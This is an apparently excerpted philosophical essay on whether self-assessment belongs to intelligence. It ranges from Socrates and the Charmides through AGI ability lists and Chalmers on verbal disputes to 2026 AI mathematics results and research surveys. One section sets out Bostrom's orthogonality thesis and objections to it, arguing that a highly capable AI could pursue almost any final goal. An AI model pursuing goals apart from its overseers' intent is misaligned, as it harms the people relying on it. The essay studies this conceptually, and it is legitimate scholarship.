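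So even a perfectly rational person can be unsure how sure to be, which is a good reason not to demand perfect self-assessment of anyone. Some people can still be better at it than others. A surveyor who estimates the errors in his measurements will draw a better map than someone who ignores them, even though his estimates also contain errors. Doubting one thing also requires trusting something else. The pilot can distrust her arithmetic only because she trusts the altimeter and what she has read about hypoxia. Elga has argued that for this reason we can't doubt everything at once.

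### Socrates and the craftsmen

In Plato's *Apology* (1914 translation), Socrates tells the jury at his trial how he got his reputation for wisdom. His friend Chaerephon had asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess said nobody was. This puzzled Socrates, who didn't think he was wise, so he went looking for a wiser man. He began with a politician who thought he was wise and turned out not to be. Socrates decided that he was wiser than this man in one small thing, that "what I do not know I do not think I know either".

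Socrates found that the poets could not explain their own poems. The craftsmen did know many fine things that he didn't, but each of them, being good at his craft, thought he was also very wise about the most important matters. Socrates asked himself whether he would rather have both their knowledge and their folly or neither, and answered that he was better off as he was.

Socrates' choice only resembles a preference for the calibrated ignoramus over the overconfident solver. The solver is overconfident about the questions she answers, but the craftsmen were not overconfident about their crafts. A shoemaker who makes excellent shoes and has foolish opinions about politics is still the right person to ask for shoes. Socrates was not much like the ignoramus either, since he could find the weak point in a stranger's argument, which takes considerable ability. He was also choosing what kind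 of person to be, not ranking anyone's intelligence. His choice shows how highly he valued knowing one's limits, but we can value a quality highly without counting it as intelligence, as we do with kindness.

### The doubts in the *Charmides*

Plato also wrote the best-known attack on the idea of knowing what one knows, in the *Charmides* (1914 translation). Socrates and his friend Critias try to define temperance, a virtue that for the Greeks included good sense as well as self-control. Critias says that it is self-knowledge, which he describes as knowledge of itself, of every other kind of knowledge, and of ignorance. A temperate person could then tell what she and other people know and what they only think they know.

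Socrates doubts that there can be a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge. Nobody has a kind of sight that sees no colours, only itself and other sights, or a fear that is only of fears. He doesn't claim to have proved such knowledge impossible, and says that it would take a great man to settle the matter. His comparisons are evidence against that kind of knowledge, but not against ordinary confidence, which is always about something other than itself, such as whether the pilot has enough fuel.

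He then supposes that such knowledge exists and asks what we could learn from it. We know about health through medicine and about buildings through the builder's art. A man who had only knowledge of knowledge could therefore know *that* he knows something, but not *what* he knows. Nor could he tell a real doctor from a fraud, because he would have to check whether the doctor's words and treatments were right, and only another doctor can do that.

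Kruger and Dunning's "dual burden" is a modern version of this argument, and it is often true that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as finding it. But knowing that one doesn't know can still be useful. A student who notices that she is only guessing can look the answer up, even if she couldn't say what is wrong with her guess. A patient can also test a doctor without learning medicine by counting how many of the doctor's confident predictions come true, as we would with a weather forecaster. That takes many cases, and outcomes the patient can see for himself, so it doesn't help someone choosing a doctor for the first time.

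Socrates also doubts that the ability would be as useful as people think, even if it did tell us what we know. He grants that people wouldn't attempt what they couldn't do, and that no false doctor, pilot or general would deceive us. We would be healthier and safer, and have better shoes. But we would not necessarily live well or be happy, because that takes a different kind of knowledge, the knowledge of good and evil.

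This last doubt is a weak reason to exclude self-assessment from intelligence, because skill at geometry counts as intelligence and doesn't tell us how to live either. It is a bigger problem for people who think self-assessment belongs to wisdom instead.

### Whether it belongs to wisdom instead

Some interpreters find a theory of wisdom in the *Apology*. On the simplest version, people are wise if and only if they believe they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older article *Wisdom* objects that many people correctly believe they are not wise. On a better version, a wise person believes she knows something if and only if she does. But no human being would pass that test, since even people like Einstein and Gandhi were sometimes wrong about what they knew.

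Requiring only that she has very good reasons for whatever she thinks she knows would excuse honest mistakes of that kind. It would not exclude someone nobody would go to for advice, who knows a few unimportant things and claims to know nothing else. She closely resembles the calibrated ignoramus. The same example shows that self-assessment isn't sufficient for intelligence or for wisdom, so making it part of wisdom instead of intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty.

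*Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026) lists humility among the virtues that wise people tend to have, along with open-mindedness, courage and empathy. The *Analects* of Confucius and the *Daodejing* also connect wisdom with knowing one's own ignorance. Most philosophers now think that wisdom is mainly a grasp of how to live well. Stephen Grimm's account includes a kind of self-knowledge, since he argues that a wise person must know what is good for people, how near she is to having it, and how to get it.

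The translator needs a different kind of self-knowledge. She can know which clauses she guessed without having any idea how to live. *The Routledge Handbook of Virtue Epistemology* describes an assassin who shoots superbly and chooses her shots well. Her shots can be fully apt, although they are horrible murders. She judges her own abilities better than a reckless assassin does. If wisdom requires goodness, as Aristotle thought, neither of them is wise, so the difference between them can't be a difference in wisdom. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb thinks a deeply evil person could be wise, but he means someone who knows how to live well, and choosing shots well doesn't show that the assassin knows this.

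Self-assessment may still be part of wisdom, since a person who gives advice on matters she doesn't understand is not wise. But one ability can belong to both concepts, just as memory helps with both learning a language and playing chess. Anyone who calls self-assessment wisdom and not intelligence needs a further reason. The usual reason is that it is a virtue of character, but that fits the case of the pilot who can't bring herself to turn back much better than it fits the translator's.

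### Two lists of abilities

Researchers who want to measure general intelligence in machines have had to decide what to include, and two recent lists of ten abilities differ on self-assessment. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind made metacognition one of their ten, alongside such abilities as perception, memory and reasoning. They divide it into three parts:

- Knowledge about oneself, including one's limitations and habits.
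- Monitoring, which includes confidence calibration, noticing one's errors, and judging how well one has learned something.
- Control, meaning the use of what one has noticed to correct mistakes or choose a better way to learn.

Hendrycks and colleagues have no such heading, only their requirement not to make things up.

Much of the difference between the two lists comes from their sources. Hendrycks and colleagues started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on tests that rarely require people to say how sure they are. Burnell and colleagues drew more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, where researchers have long studied self-monitoring. So the absence of metacognition from the first list is weak evidence that it isn't part of intelligence. Its presence on the second shows that researchers think it is important, but that doesn't quite establish that it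 is part of intelligence.

The two groups would also report a system with poor self-assessment differently. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten components, so a system that does everything else perfectly would lose few marks or none. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on each of ten abilities separately. They argue that a system behind people on even one of these can't match the generality of human intelligence. This makes good self-assessment necessary for human-level *general* intelligence but not for intelligence itself, so the solver can still be called intelligent. They also expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still have to show this. They add that good tests of metacognition are scarce.

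Two of their other decisions help the opponents of inclusion. They remark that knowledge about oneself could be a special case of knowledge about the world, which is what an opponent says about the solver looking up her past results. They also treat a system's willingness to take risks as a tendency, not an ability, and leave it off the list. On their account, the solver's overconfidence would not count against her ability if it is really boldness, but it would if she can't tell which of her answers are guesses.

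Legg, the most senior of the DeepMind researchers, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 as the title for a book. The book described such systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" as well as the ability to solve many kinds of problem. By that description, the solver's machine counterpart could answer every exam question and still not qualify if it lacked self-understanding.

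## What depends on the definition

The researchers who drew up the two lists of ten abilities could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it has general intelligence. Their disagreement might be about the system or only about what "general intelligence" means.

### Dropping the word

The philosopher William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, keeping the trunk between them. James said the man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people see that the phrase has two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

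In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if people seem to disagree about the world only because they disagree about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and see whether they can still state a disagreement. People arguing over whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. But if people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet agree about its size and orbit, it is hard to find anything else they disagree about.

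For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with numbered terms. Let intelligence-1 be getting right answers, intelligence-2 be good judgement, and intelligence-3 be either of these plus self-assessment. Everyone can then agree that the overconfident solver has plenty of intelligence-1 but falls short on intelligence-3. If somebody insists that we still don't know which of the three is *really* intelligence, Chalmers would reply that the only remaining question is how people use the word, which a survey can answer.

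But most people who argue about intelligence disagree about more than the word. Even if they stopped using it, Sternberg and Gottfredson would still disagree about whether practical know-how is separate from general ability, and Sackett and his critics would still disagree about how well test scores predict job performance. Chalmers calls such disputes partly verbal. The philosopher Miranda Vilchis distinguishes disputes about terms, concepts and things, and the two disputes above are mostly about things.

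The test can fail if a language has no other way to state the disagreement. If the only moral word in a language were "good", its speakers could not state a moral disagreement without it, but the disagreement might still be real. Chalmers thinks this happens only with the most basic concepts. "Intelligence" doesn't seem to be one of them, since the three numbered definitions don't use the word.

### Choosing a concept for its purpose

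If several concepts are available, we can choose the one that suits our purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one that serves a particular purpose better. Chalmers similarly advises us to ask what we want to use a concept for instead of what a thing really is. Different purposes may need different concepts, and he expects this to be normal in philosophy.

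The choice of definition can have practical consequences. Chalmers points out that whether people count an act as torture can make a grave difference to their attitudes towards it, even if they agree about what happened. "Intelligent" is a word of praise, and the label "artificial general intelligence" can be worth money. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever fixes the definition of AGI also affects company valuations, the timing of regulation and some contracts. A company that profits from a definition may still have chosen a good one, but others have reason to check.

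People can't make a word mean whatever they like. Stanovich used "intelligence" narrowly because people already associate it with IQ, and a new definition doesn't erase that association.

### Schools and employers

Suppose a school has a thousand applicants for a hundred places. If it selects for right answers, it will set a structured test and admit the top hundred. The number of them who would also rank in the top hundred for practical judgement depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated.

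| Correlation | Pupils in the top hundred on both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| .25 | 19 |
| .50 | 32 |

Sternberg and his colleagues found correlations of up to .25 between IQ and tacit knowledge. If the correlation is .25 and both abilities follow bell curves, a school that switched from selecting pupils by one to selecting them by the other would replace about four-fifths of them.

The school can make this decision by asking what the places are for, without settling what intelligence is. If its lessons consist mostly of set problems, pupils who are good at these will probably gain most from them, whether or not they are the most intelligent. An employer can likewise use structured interviews because they predict performance better than ability tests do, without deciding whether an interview measures intelligence.

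The definition of "intelligent" matters more when the word appears in a rule. Suppose a farmer's will leaves money to educate "the most intelligent child in Usenge". The trustees can't drop the word, so they should first try to find out what the farmer meant by it. If he left no clue, they can consider what the money is for. School fees might do most for a child with a large vocabulary, while an apprenticeship with a healer might do more for a child who knows herbs.

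Labels can also mislead the people who receive them. If a girl who knows dozens of medicines is called unintelligent because she did badly on a vocabulary test, she may think the label describes much more than her result on that test.

### Whom to defer to

People often care how intelligent someone is because they want advice, and they usually can't check the advice themselves. Suppose a woman consults two advisers on a hundred matters each. The first is right about eighty and sounds equally sure of all hundred. The second is right about only seventy but says which fifty answers she is sure of, and forty-nine of those are right. The woman gains 1 point when she follows right advice, loses some number of points when she follows wrong advice, and neither gains nor loses when she ignores advice. The table gives the highest score she can expect from each adviser.

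| Cost of following wrong advice | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 48 |
| 3 | 20 | 46 |
| 9 | 0 | 40 |

The first adviser is better unless the penalty for a mistake exceeds about 1.6 points, in which case the second is. If the penalty exceeds 4 points, the woman should ignore the first adviser completely, even though he is right four times out of five.

People who define intelligence as giving right answers rank the first adviser higher, and people who count self-assessment may prefer the second. Neither ranking settles whom the woman should consult, because that depends on how much a mistake would harm her. She would be wrong to take "he is very intelligent" to mean "you can rely on whatever he tells you".

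An adviser's self-assessment matters less if somebody else can check the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts to prove ten mathematical results. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought the model's attempt at the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Even the model's makers could not reliably identify its wrong answers. If a computer can check a proof line by line, readers don't need to know how confident its author was.

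Few advisers outside mathematics can offer that, and checking takes time. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who helped lead a survey of scientists, told Scientific American that 89% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% spend more than a quarter. Scientists would do some checking anyway, but they could do less if a tool reliably marked its guesses.

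### Whether intelligence is neutral about ends

A good adviser may still have bad aims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, so a mind's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other. One of his examples is an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

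Bostrom allows some exceptions to his claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that the combinations are possible, not that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they chose.

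Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence, which is roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This resembles what Aristotle called cleverness. Under this definition, the thesis is plausible, because working out how to count sand doesn't require any view about whether sand is worth counting.

David Hume's theory of motivation supports it too. Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, the sand-counter could learn everything there is to know and still want only to count sand. Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right, though. Even if some beliefs can motivate people on their own, a strong enough desire might outweigh them, or a very intelligent mind might never hold them.

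Some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Bostrom leaves open whether the man is irrational, but says he might be excellent at planning and therefore very intelligent.

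People who think intelligence includes judging which ends are worth pursuing will reject the thesis. They can say that a mind devoted to counting sand is a fool, however well it plans. But even without the word "intelligence", they still have to say whether a machine could be superb at predicting, planning and getting its way while caring only about counting sand. If it could, refusing to call it intelligent would not make it any less powerful. Bostrom chose his definition for a similar reason, to work out what different systems would do.

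Including the ability to ask good questions in the definition of intelligence doesn't by itself refute the thesis. The sand-counter would ask good questions about tides and sieves, because the answers would help it count, but it would not ask whether counting was a waste of time. The thesis is in doubt only if intelligence includes judging which questions are worth asking for their own sake.

People still disagree about whether a mind that was good enough at achieving its goals would also have good goals. Someone who thinks it would might argue that there are moral facts, that a good enough reasoner would discover them, and that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. Bostrom can accept the first and third claims, but he replies that a mind might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability it takes to understand moral facts fully.

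In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) considers this objection and others, including the messiness of human motives. Few people have one fixed final goal. The woman whose father keeps falling works out what she wants partly by thinking about what to do. If advanced minds were like hers, their final goals would often be unclear, and the thesis would be harder to apply to them.

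In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goals could exist. He argues for this first with idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model too demanding for any real computer to run, and then with physically possible ones. This claim is easier to defend because he doesn't have to show how often such agents would arise, but that frequency also matters in deciding how much to worry about them.

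### The mathematics papers of October 2026

How intelligent today's AI systems are depends on the definition. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, the work of an unreleased model that it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

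*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen.

On the right-answers view, this is very high intelligence. The model made progress on only about one problem in eleven, but people had failed to solve these problems, and the model was not reciting stored answers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". They apply one of his favourite tricks to two very different problems.

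If intelligence includes asking good questions, the case that the model is intelligent is incomplete. People posed the problems, so they had already judged what was worth proving. The results don't show whether the model could have thought of the problems itself, because nobody asked it to.

Asking and answering are also harder to separate inside the proofs. One of the problems was whether any procedure can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole numbers. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof does not need such a definition. Finding a different proof means finding different smaller questions to answer, so a system that solves hard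 problems must be good at asking some kinds of question.

A group of mathematicians, the Association for Human Mathematics, objected to the release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replies by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught genius Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all those strange identities. Aaronson also thinks mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the papers if they understood them. This is a reason to keep human understanding central, since neither the right answers nor the questions supply it.

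Different definitions of AGI also give different verdicts on the same systems. One claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Aguilera Briones checked this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions based on performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on psychological theory or efficient learning, and definitions based on replacing workers required evidence that nobody had supplied. Some of these verdicts may have changed, because scores on the ARC puzzles, for instance, have risen enormously, but the definitions still differ on what to measure.

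### Whether good questions are now scarce

China Daily's *Why good questions beat answers in AI era* (2026) reports, as an insight from a conference, that AI can answer anything but can never ask a truly good question. Many people conclude that good questions will be scarce once answers are easy to get.

A September 2026 survey of 637 British and American scientists (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*, 2026) is evidence against this. On average, the scientists believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. These scientists have more ideas than they can test. However, they came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the figures are their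 own impressions.

One reply is that answers are still hard to get in most of science. A computer can check a proof, but to find out what a protein does, somebody has to make it and test it in a living system. We therefore can't tell from the survey what will be scarce if experiments become easy as well. In mathematics, where answers have become much easier to get, OpenAI had no trouble finding 4,000 questions, and the model made no reported progress on about nine-tenths of them.

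Another reply is that a backlog of hypotheses may contain few good ones. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that AI helps individual scientists but narrows what science as a whole studies. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents propose explanations for scientific observations. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.7 points below the reference explanations on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones.

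A poor choice of question can also stop a capable system from making a discovery. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), AI systems had to find the law behind a simulated system with three variables. If a system's early measurements all missed a narrow peak, a smooth curve fitted them well, and nothing prompted it to measure between them. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 found the correct law in all ten trials in which it measured at three or more positions along the crucial variable. It could revise its ideas after an unexpected result, but it didn't always look in the right place.

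The claim that good questions are scarce is partly right if a good question is one whose answer is worth what it takes to get it. When ideas are plentiful and tests are expensive, somebody has to choose which ideas to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) says the choice should depend on how plausible an idea is, how much testing it would cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

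The claim that AI can never ask a good question is much weaker. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked it to propose what to investigate. When working out a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all work for OpenAI, but they had no obvious reason to play down what ChatGPT contributes.

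### What separates humans from mice

Some people think all these definitions are too narrow. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a web page that accompanies a book about AI, answers the complaint that charismatic politicians and pop stars often do better in life than clever people. It defines intelligence as the property that separates humans from mice rather than nerds from jocks. This definition includes charisma, a soldier's aim and the engineering that took people to the moon.

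Defining intelligence broadly, as everything human minds can do, has advantages. Charisma depends on the brain as much as algebra does, and no single exam subject explains why humans, unlike mice, build cities. Anyone asking what would happen if machines could do everything human minds can do needs a word for all those abilities together. The broad definition also includes judging, asking questions and assessing oneself without a separate argument for each.

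The broad sense of intelligence is less useful for comparing people, since it groups the solver and the ignoramus together, apart from mice. It is also hard to apply to a machine that has only some of the abilities it covers, as GPT-5 did. A defender of the broad sense has to say how many of these abilities a machine needs, and whether proving theorems that no human could prove makes up for a missing one.
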